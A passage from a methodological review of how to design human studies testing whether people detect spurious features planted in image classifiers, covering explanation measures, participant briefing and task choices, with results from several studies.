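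The designer also chooses how strongly the model relies on the irrelevant feature. A model that uses only the tag gives absurd answers when the tag is missing. One that combines the tag with the bones gives sensible answers most of the time, which is more realistic and harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues vary the strength by raising *r* from 0.5, where only the mark is informative, to 1.0, where the model can use either source. Li and colleagues set the strength directly, and their agent's descriptions fitted less well when the reliance was weaker.

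Errors among the displayed examples can reveal the flaw without any explanation, as with the two misclassified animals in the wolf and husky test. Participants in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues relied mainly on wrong predictions, even though they had heat maps. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers should show only correct outputs, or the same number of errors from the flawed and sound models. To test whether an overseer would catch the flaw in ordinary use, they should include errors at about the rate expected there.

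The same reasoning applies to overall accuracy, because a participant who prefers the more accurate model may seem to have detected a flaw. Which model looks better depends on the test data. In the audio study, the bird classifier trained with wind scored 0.889 on windy clips, while the other classifier scored 0.762 on clips without wind, which matched its own training. On the clips without wind, the classifier trained with wind scored 0.713. Researchers should therefore match the two models' accuracy on the kind of examples that participants will see. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes one way to hold a model to a chosen accuracy, which is to limit its training data and the number of training steps. These limits can change what a model relies on, so researchers must measure the spurious score after applying them.

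A small pilot can show whether the test's overall difficulty is about right. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) asked 30 people to judge a model from its sorted outputs alone; 43% identified one of its two planted flaws and 47% identified the other. Those rates leave room for an explanation to help. If nearly everyone finds the flaw from the outputs, the test can't measure what the explanation contributes.

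### Checklist before recruiting participants

1. Name the planted feature and the target class, and write down why the feature is irrelevant. Ask a specialist if this takes subject knowledge.
2. Train several flawed and several sound models from different random starting points.
3. Compute the spurious score of every model that participants will see, using new images that lack the feature. Record the counts as well as the score.
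4. For each sound model, repeat this for every planted feature and every class.
5. Add a neutral mark in place of the planted feature and confirm that few answers change.
6. Test the flawed model on the feature alone and on images where the feature and the real evidence conflict. Record whether it also uses the real evidence.
7. Match the accuracy of the flawed and sound models on the kind of images that participants will see. Recompute the spurious scores after any retraining.
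8. Choose the images to display and count the errors among them for each model. Check whether someone could work out the flaw from the outputs alone.
9. With more than one planted flaw, decide how many a participant must find.
10. Save the models, the displayed images and the scores so that others can check them.

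## Checking whether an explanation shows the flaw

A classifier can rely on a planted feature even when the explanation participants see doesn't show it. If participants then approve the model, their approval doesn't indicate how well they can oversee models, because they had no flaw to notice in the explanation. Researchers should therefore check that the explanations show the feature before recruiting participants.

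An explanation can fail to show the flaw for several reasons. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the sheep and cow classifier mistook a sheep without the pasted patch for a cow. A heat map of that picture could not mark the patch, which was only in the training pictures. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), the planted feature was a small white circle on every training picture of sunglasses. The heat maps came from a second network, which had been trained to explain the original, unflawed classifier. They highlighted ordinary features of the category at first, and shifted towards the circle only as the researchers adjusted the second network to the flawed classifier. Anyone who saw the first map would have had good reason to approve the model.

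### Three ways to compare heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) check heat maps with three measures, each of which gives the similarity, *S*, between two maps. Here *x* is an ordinary image and *x*⁺ is the same image with the planted feature added. *E* is the heat map for a model's output, and *g* is an ideal map that marks only the planted feature.

$$\text{known-signal detection}=S\bigl(E_{\text{flawed}}(x^{+}),\,g\bigr)$$

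$$\text{cause for concern}=S\bigl(E_{\text{flawed}}(x),\,E_{\text{sound}}(x)\bigr)$$

$$\text{false alarm}=S\bigl(E_{\text{sound}}(x^{+}),\,E_{\text{flawed}}(x^{+})\bigr)$$

Known-signal detection applies when an overseer suspects the tag and examines a tagged X-ray. A high value means the heat map marks the tag and little else.

The cause-for-concern measure applies when an overseer doesn't suspect the tag and has only untagged X-rays. A high value is bad because it means the flawed model's heat maps look just like a sound model's.

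The false alarm measure uses tagged X-rays. A high value is bad here too, because it means the sound model's maps look like the flawed model's, so an overseer might reject both models. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map *g*. Both versions compare maps, whereas the false alarm rate counts people's decisions.

The similarity *S* is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two images *a* and *b* through a small window that moves across both:

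$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Within the window, μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, and σ*ₐᵦ* the covariance, which is high when both images are bright in the same places. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. The average over all window positions is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

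### Results for the hand X-rays

The researchers tested four heat-map methods on the models that estimate age from hand X-rays. The plain gradient measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the estimate. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the X-ray. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network, dropping negative contributions.

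| Planted feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
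| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An overseer who looks at the right heat map would probably see the tag marked, given the tag's known-signal values. To get that map, she needs an X-ray with the tag on it and must ask for the explanation of the category that the tag indicates, here pre-puberty. The values for the blurred background are much lower, which means the maps hardly resemble the ideal one. Even an overseer who suspected the blur could not confirm it from these maps.

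The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give no warning of an unknown tag. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this, because its maps for the two models look much alike. The other three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' own rule, so their maps for the two models differ on untagged X-rays.

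This difference may still not help an overseer, who has only one model and no sound one to compare it with. The difference may also have nothing to do with the tag, since two sound models trained from different random starting points could differ just as much. The similarity between two sound models would be the natural baseline. If it were also about 0.37, the measure would show no sign of the flaw. A baseline of 0.80 would mean that the flaw had changed the maps, though perhaps not in a way a person could recognize.

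The false alarm values, 0.51 to 0.68, are the most worrying for an overseer. They measure how similar the heat maps are for the same two kinds of model as the cause-for-concern values, but with the tag added to the X-rays. Only the flawed model uses the tag, so adding it should make the two maps less alike. With three of the four methods, it made them more alike. With the plain gradient, for example, similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.51. The sound model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map of the tag. In the same test on photographs of dogs, the plain gradient gave the sound model a map closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed model's (0.71). An overseer who rejects every model whose heat map brightly marks the tag would therefore reject many sound models.

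### Heat maps also mark features that the model ignores

An experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this happens. The researchers made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a pale, translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The researchers trained neural networks on each version.

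The networks trained on the first version relied partly on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the watermark distributed as in that version, but 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of 0.89 on both sets of pictures.

The researchers then used five common methods to make heat maps of every test picture, with and without the watermark. They divided the average pixel importance in the watermark area by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means pixels in that area were rated twice as important as the picture's average. The table shows the average ratios on dog pictures for two of the methods and for an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

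| Watermark in the training pictures | Integrated Gradients: with watermark | Without | LRP-ε: with watermark | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.84 | 1.15 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| Never | 2.31 | 1.20 | 2.17 | 1.21 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.58 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

The heat maps highlighted the watermark in every case, most strongly for networks trained without watermarks. Depending on the method, whether the test picture contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common across classes in training explained only 2% or 3%.

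Clark and colleagues conclude that these heat maps mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. To test this further, they stored the same photographs with high numbers for dark pixels instead of light ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but three of the five methods now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. One of the three, Integrated Gradients, did so only for networks trained on watermarked photographs. In a second experiment, they varied the overall brightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave brightness more weight in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had indicated the category in training.

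The experiment may understate what heat maps can show. Clark and colleagues ignored whether a pixel counted for or against an answer, so their ratio cannot distinguish a watermark that pushes the output towards "dog" from one that pushes it away. Their flawed networks relied only partly on the watermark, and they tested only one type of network, using the methods' default settings. In the X-ray study, where the models relied much more strongly on the tag, the flawed models' maps were 0.09 to 0.21 closer to the ideal map than the sound models' maps were.

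Clark and colleagues also question the famous discovery that a classifier relied on a copyright tag in horse pictures, because a heat map might have marked the tag even if the classifier didn't rely on it. But the discovery doesn't rest on the heat map alone. The researchers also cut the tag out and pasted it onto a picture of a car, and the classifier's answers changed. An overseer who sees a tag highlighted should run the same kind of test before rejecting a model.

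### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same comparisons on two other kinds of explanation. For concept-based explanations, they used TCAV, which finds the direction in a network's internal activity that separates images with a named property from images without it. It then measures how the network's output changes after a small step in that direction. The properties were the planted features and six parts of the hand that radiologists examine to estimate age.

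TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it did not falsely flag the sound models, but it missed the blur. The scores of flawed and sound models did not differ significantly for the six parts of the hand. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but an overseer who tested only medically sensible properties would have had no clear warning. The researchers also tried a method that searches for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

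Some newer concept methods can mislead in a different way. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes models trained with a shortcut at four strengths. As a model relies less on the real concepts, its accuracy on clean pictures falls, and an explanation should assign those concepts less importance. On photographs of faces, one version of a method called PCBM assigned them more importance instead (a correlation of −0.84 between importance and clean accuracy). Of the methods compared, only the paper's own produced importance scores that moved in the right direction on both image collections.

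Rankings of training examples also depend on the overseer's choice of input. When the researchers gave the flawed model a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked training examples had tags. An overseer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose such an X-ray or to look for tags among the results. The flawed models even scored higher on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the same category as the input, which could give an overseer false confidence.

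### A program in place of the overseer

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disagree that explanations are ineffective against unknown flaws and criticise the three measures. They made ideal heat maps, which marked a planted stripe whenever the flawed model would use it, and others of random noise. The measures hardly distinguished the two kinds. The ideal maps scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990, and the noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996.

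This seems to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues, who found a similarity below 0.00023 between two images of random noise. The scale of the noise may explain the difference. Two unrelated noise images have a covariance of about zero, so if their average brightness is the same, SSIM is roughly *c*₂/(2σ² + *c*₂). With the usual *c*₂ of 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a similarity of about 0.01, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 gives 0.99. Faint maps can therefore score as nearly identical whatever they contain. Anyone who reports these measures should also report them for noise on the same scale as the heat maps.

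Cardozo and colleagues replace the similarity index with a second classifier that plays the part of the overseer:

1. For each planted feature, they train 100 flawed and 100 sound models to classify simple shapes.
2. They make explanations with 70 models of each kind and label each explanation "flawed" or "sound".
3. They train the second classifier to predict this label from the explanation alone.
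4. They test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind, using new images. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured as cross-entropy in bits, is

$$\ell = 1-D_{JS}$$

where *D*_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 when flawed and sound models produce the same explanations equally often and 1 when their explanations never coincide. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Unlike SSIM, it allows a direct comparison of heat maps with other kinds of explanation.

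| Pictures | Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Heat maps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes | Training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Flat shapes | Concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes | Heat maps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3D shapes | Training examples | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3D shapes | Concepts | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

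Every score is above 0.5, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about the flaw. For 3D shapes, the heat maps revealed the flawed models almost every time, even when the picture lacked the planted feature and belonged to a category that never had it in training. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

That last result is also a reason for caution. The invented ideal heat maps scored only 0.49 on such pictures, because a map that shows exactly what the model relies on looks the same for both models there. The real maps must have contained some other difference. It could be a side effect of training on altered pictures, and the second classifier could have learned to recognise that side effect much as a flawed model learns a tag. To check whether the second classifier had learned anything general about flaws, researchers could train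 it on models with a planted square and test it on models with a planted stripe.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they test different things. SSIM approximates what a viewer would see when comparing two heat maps, whereas a trained classifier can use any consistent difference, however faint. The classifier was also trained on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which had the flaw it had to detect. The engineer with the knee model sees only one model and has no labelled examples to compare it with, so the explanations can contain information about a flaw that she cannot use. This fits the study in which Adebayo and colleagues showed explanations to 200 people and found that blinded participants did not reliably reject flawed models.

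A low score is more useful than a high one when planning a human test. If a well-trained classifier can't do better than chance, participants are unlikely to, and a test with that display would be wasted. But a score near 1 doesn't guarantee that people can see the difference.

### Combining heat maps from many pictures

Information too faint to see in one heat map may become visible when a program combines many. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes tables that summarise how much importance each kind of image region receives. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the tested model's ranking of regions with that of a model trained on balanced data. This provides the comparison that the knee engineer lacks, but balancing the data requires somebody to already suspect a particular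 attribute.

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy, the grouping program that had revealed the aeroplane classifier's use of padding. They used small collections, mostly of 1,000 pictures, in which exceptions to the spurious correlation were very rare. SpRAy worked well when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. In a collection of face photographs, most of the faces with a bold watermark were smiling. SpRAy put 30 pictures into the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the spurious feature was a person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

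Automatic grouping almost never worked, so even for the good results, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and then draw the groups by hand on a map of the results. They knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups. SpRAy also picked up features that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some tissue images. Finding such features could be useful in a real audit, but here they hid the planted flaw.

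The same study compared five methods for correcting flawed models. One, based on counterfactual explanations, changes a picture until the flawed model's answer flips, and a judge then decides whether the category has actually changed. If the watermark on a face has become bolder but the mouth is the same, the picture goes back into the training data with its original label. This method was the most accurate in six of nine cases, counting each combination of category and spurious feature equally. It raised accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% on one version of the watermarked faces but did not improve it on one set of tissue images.

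Counterfactuals are promising for blinded participants because the judge needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to know about the watermark. In this study, however, the judge was another model, trained on balanced data, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the watermark. Researchers who plan to show counterfactuals can first count how often the category really changes. If it changes much less often for the flawed model than for the sound one, and the planted feature changes instead, the counterfactuals will show participants evidence of the flaw.

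## Choosing participants and deciding what to tell them

Even when a display reveals a model's flaw, the test result depends on who views the display and what they already know. The students in the wolf and husky test had taken machine-learning courses, and one question pointed them towards the flaw. Later studies recruited people with other backgrounds and varied the briefing, from no hint to an explicit warning about possible spurious features.

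### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

For their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. Each screen showed pictures of four dog breeds with the model's answers and heat maps. Participants rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They then picked one of four prepared reasons for the rating or wrote their own.

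The models sorted dogs into ten breeds. The researchers introduced the flaw by giving each breed its own background in the training pictures, so every beagle stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. For comparison, they used a normal model and several models with other defects, including one trained on random labels. The table gives the median ratings, with the means in brackets where the paper reports them.

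| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Flawed (relies on backgrounds) | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Mislabelled | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

SmoothGrad's median of 2 and mean of 1.31 for the mislabelled model cannot both be right, because on a scale that starts at 1, a median of 2 requires a mean of at least 1.5. The paper may have swapped two of the methods. Either way, participants clearly rejected that model.

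Participants rejected the model trained on mislabelled data mainly because its answers were wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, "mislabelled" means that 10% of the training labels were false, but for the human test the researchers randomised all of them. The model could therefore do no better than chance, and anyone who knew the breeds could see that. Wrong answers also led participants to reject a model whose last layer the researchers had reset and a model tested on breeds absent from its training data.

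The researchers tested the flawed model on pictures with the matching backgrounds, so its flaw did not show in this way. With each heat-map method, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model for sale. Users of Integrated Gradients gave the flawed model a slightly higher mean rating than the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can reveal a flaw without leading people to a reliable decision.

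The study had no group that saw the answers without heat maps, so it can't show how much of the fall from 4 to 2 the maps caused. The pasted backgrounds could also have made people suspicious, as Sixt and colleagues warned. Participants may also have relied on the answers because they could recognise the dogs. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would do the same in a task they know nothing about.

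### Telling some participants what to look for

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with the missing control group. They also randomly assigned participants to be told about possible spurious features (the informed group) or not (the blinded group). The 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The explanations were SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores from TCAV, and rankings of influential training examples.

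| Display | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, blinded | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Answers only (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are medians. An asterisk marks a result the researchers report as statistically significant; they compared each explanation's mean rating with the control group's.

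Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led blinded participants to conclusively reject the flawed model, and that informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. That holds if rejection means a median rating below 3. But blinded participants rated the flawed model 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations. The sound model's rating stayed at 4 with heat maps or TCAV, so participants who saw these were less willing to deploy the flawed model than the sound one, although nobody had told them what to look for. Rankings of training examples did not produce this difference, because they lowered the sound model's rating to 3 as well.

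The usefulness of a 3 depends on what happens after the overseer gives it. If a hospital deploys every model that its overseer doesn't reject, the flawed model goes into use. But if an undecided overseer can order another test, such as adding the tag to some images and counting the changed answers, her doubt may be enough to keep the model out of use.

TCAV's success with informed participants is also less clear than it looks. With TCAV, informed participants rated the flawed model 2 and the sound model 3, while blinded participants rated them 3 and 4. The gap between the models was one point in both groups, so the briefing may just have made people stricter with every model. TCAV looks better when compared with the informed control group, which rated the flawed model 4 and the sound model 3. Relative to that group, TCAV lowered the flawed model's rating by two points and left the sound model's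 unchanged.

In the control group, which saw no explanations, blinded participants gave both models a 4, while informed participants gave the sound model a 3 and the flawed model a 4. People who hear that something may be wrong, but have no way to check, may become suspicious of the wrong model.

Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle these points. If 13 people out of 25 answer 4 and the rest answer 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. For the flawed model, the one-point gap between heat maps and control was significant among blinded participants but not among informed ones. For the sound model, blinded users of heat maps differed significantly from the control group although both medians were 4, so the table doesn't show the direction of the difference. Researchers using such a scale should report how many people chose each rating.

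SmoothGrad users gave the flawed model a 2 in 2020, and both groups of SmoothGrad users gave it a 3 in 2022. The later study used a tag, stripes and a blur instead of whole new backgrounds, its question was about deployment instead of sale, and its participants had less experience. Any of these differences could explain the higher rating.

The 200 participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people with major familiarity, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. The paper discusses what explanations can do "in the hands of a practitioner", but only about a quarter of the participants were researchers or practitioners, and the medians combine all five groups. So the result is weaker evidence about the engineer with the knee model than the paper's wording suggests.

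### A warning that names no feature

Many real overseers are only partly informed. They may have learned in a training course that classifiers can rely on irrelevant features, without knowing which feature to expect. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested people who had received a general warning of this kind.

Their 59 participants, from a university participant pool, evaluated an AI that supposedly classified photographs of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The researchers simulated its decisions and explanations. Each explanation consisted of five other photographs that activated the AI in a similar way. If the AI had used a feature, all five photographs shared it with the original; otherwise, only two or three did. Five photographs with the same background as the original would therefore suggest that the AI had used the background.

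Participants first watched a five-and-a-half-minute video. Using the recognition of a dog as an example, it warned that the photographs in an explanation could be too similar to the original, which raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other images. Participants then judged 128 cases. In each, they said whether the AI's decision was correct, then saw the explanation and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

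| Feature | Mean rating when all five photographs shared it | Mean rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Person's distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features are relevant to danger, and participants preferred an AI that used them. The background was irrelevant, because the researchers took all the photographs at one railway test site and the scenes differed only superficially. Participants should have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same, but they rated it about equally whether or not it did (p = 0.100).

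The published test statistic, F(1, 58) = 2.8, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 3.1 points for the difference between the two ratings, where positive values favour the repeated background. The p-value of 0.100 does not prove that the ratings are equal, but if participants penalised the AI at all for using the background, the average penalty was probably less than half a point out of 100.

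Müller and Klausing also looked at individual participants, because an average difference near zero could come from two groups with opposite preferences. For 40 participants, the two ratings differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred the repeated background, and only 5 preferred the varied one.

The preference for a repeated background appeared mainly when the AI seemed to ignore the person's distance from the tracks. This case is more dangerous because the AI appears to use the background instead of the most important feature. When all three relevant features stayed the same, the background made no difference (p = 0.696).

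Müller and Klausing suggest several reasons. Participants may have found it hard to judge what the AI was using, and instead judged whether the things they saw mattered for danger. The background doesn't, so they would have ignored it. They may also have wanted the AI to get something right, and so let a matching scene partly make up for a wrong distance. More speculatively, people who explain something to each other often keep irrelevant details constant so that the important difference stands out, and participants may have thought the repeated background served this purpose.

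The task may also have contributed. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job in one case at a time, and the AI could rely on the background without making an error in that case. Someone who fully understood the warning could therefore still have given a high rating. The AI also seemed to use the background in only some cases, so participants never had a single flawed model to reject. The experiment shows that people did not count an irrelevant feature against the AI in their ratings, but it is weaker evidence that they would have approved the AI for use on a railway.

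A clearer warning might help, but Müller and Klausing doubt it would solve the problem. In their experiment, the same scene appeared in every photograph. In practice, the photographs might have only sunny weather or a rural setting in common, which is much harder to notice.

### Whether experience helps

We might expect better results from people who build models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a notebook with 1994 census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. The first was SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input features. The second was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature so that each effect can be plotted.

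The researchers built common problems into the task and asked a question about each one. They counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing in the answer.

| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| For 10% of the high earners, the recorded age was 38, the average for the whole data set | 4 of 11 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
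| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The model was trained on data from 1994 but was to be used on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Participants had to suggest improvements from only 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The false ages are a planted spurious feature, since a recorded age of 38 predicted a high income only because the researchers had altered the data. The plot showed a spike at that age, and the question was about the relation between age and income. Seven of the 11 participants still expressed no doubt. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

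Most participants recognised the last two problems in the table, which they could do from general knowledge of machine learning. To recognise the first four, they had to notice something wrong in the data, and they succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%). They were still confident that they understood the displays, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With only 11 participants and no group without a tool, the study can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them.

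Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few mentioned any suspicion, and the group rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents considered it ready.

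Respondents with more experience were only slightly more sceptical. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One respondent with four years of experience saw a rearranged display and reported no red flags.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners that compared people who had interpretability tools with people who had only the ordinary code and data. Those with static displays spent a fifth as much time on the task, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. Neither interactive tools nor previous experience prevented the problem. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. An explanation may therefore discourage experienced people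 from doing checks they would otherwise have done, so a test with experts also needs a group that sees no explanation.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger data from the *Titanic*. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. Because the groups were small and the scores varied, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points and could easily be due to chance.

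The experts' responses to suspicious outputs are more informative. Several noticed signs of a problem in the data or the model but blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognised that SHAP had helped to expose the problem. In a test with a flawed model, an expert who blames the tool could see evidence of the flaw, dismiss it as a fault of the display and approve the model. Researchers will notice this only if they ask for reasons as well as a rating.

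### Checking what participants know

Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble finding genuine experts. They first advertised on public forums and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round, recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts, and asked participants to describe their work before the task. They also dropped a questionnaire in which people rated their own skills, because almost everyone rated themselves highly.

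Researchers who recruit online now have to expect that some participants will paste the images and questions into a chatbot, and those participants' answers no longer test human oversight. Live video sessions are slower and more expensive, but they may be the only reliable option for a small group of specialists. For larger groups, researchers can ask technical questions that require an explanation in the participant's own words, and report how many people they excluded.

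Knowledge of the subject matter is also relevant, not just experience with machine learning. An engineer may know that classifiers can exploit a hospital tag but not whether a bright region of the hand matters for estimating age, while a radiologist may know the anatomy but never have heard of spurious features. Researchers should record both kinds of knowledge separately, particularly when clinicians take part.

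### Keeping blinded participants blinded

Researchers can reveal the flaw by accident even if the briefing doesn't mention it. For example, a blinded participant who sees "hospital tag" in TCAV's list of properties learns what to suspect. A study that uses such a display should add several plausible properties that the model doesn't use and report the whole list.

Judging more than one model can also alert participants to the kind of flaw being tested. A participant who notices that the first model relies on a tag will look for tags when judging the second. Researchers can give each person only one model, which requires more people, or analyse everyone's first judgement separately. They should also ask any questions about irrelevant features after the final rating, because such questions are hints. At the end, they can ask blinded participants whether they suspected a particular feature and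 when they first thought of it.

If the briefing for informed participants mentions only the planted tag, they can reject every model whose heat map highlights a tag without considering whether the model relies on it. Listing several possible features, most of them absent or unused, makes this harder. People who judge the sound model must get the same list, because the briefing itself can lower a sound model's rating.

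### What each choice allows researchers to conclude

The same result can mean different things depending on what participants were told. In this table, participants succeed when they reject the flawed model and accept the sound one.

| What participants know | If they succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about possible flaws | People like them can find this flaw unprompted with this display | They may not have thought to look, or the display may be unreadable |
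| Models can rely on irrelevant features | A general warning is enough for this flaw | The warning was too vague, or they could not apply it to the display |
| Which features might be present | The display lets people confirm a suspicion | The display is of little use even to people who know what to look for |

It is hard to tell why blinded participants failed without an informed group to compare them with. If informed participants succeed with the same display, the display contains usable evidence, and the blinded group failed because they didn't know what to look for. If both groups fail, a better briefing alone is unlikely to help.

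Specialists might notice a flaw that people without training miss, but testing experts does not guarantee the best possible performance, since the data scientists overlooked obvious problems and sometimes blamed the tool. Researchers who want to know whether hospital engineers would stop a flawed X-ray model should recruit hospital engineers and give them the briefing they would get at work, because results from students may not apply to them.

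## Choosing what participants must do

Researchers can ask participants whether they would deploy a model, what it relies on, or what it will answer next, and these questions measure different things. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, though the paper doesn't report how many did so. Similarly, at least one student in the wolf and husky test named snow as a feature but still trusted the classifier.

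These people may simply have thought the model was accurate enough. Whether someone would deploy a model depends on both what they noticed and the standard they apply. Hospitals care about this decision because it determines whether the flawed model is used. But researchers who want to know whether people notice a flaw must also ask participants for something else.

| Task | What success shows | What it leaves open |
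|---|---|---|
| Say whether you would deploy the model | The person would keep this model out of use | Whether she noticed the flaw |
| Say in your own words what the model uses | She noticed the feature without a prompt | Whether she would act on it |
| Rate a list of features as relevant or irrelevant to the model | She can tell used features from unused ones when asked | Whether she would have thought of them |
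| Predict the model's next answer | She has learned a rule that matches its behaviour | Whether she thinks the rule is a bad one |
| Choose between two models | She can tell which is better | Whether she would reject the worse one on its own |
| Mark features for removal | She can tell which of the displayed features are irrelevant | Whether she would have looked for any |

### Rating features: Peeky and Stretchy

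Sixt and colleagues asked people to rate features. Their classifier distinguished two synthetic animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs can slide inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have a leg position of at most 0.52 and Stretchies of at least 0.48. In the overlap, the two animals are equally likely.

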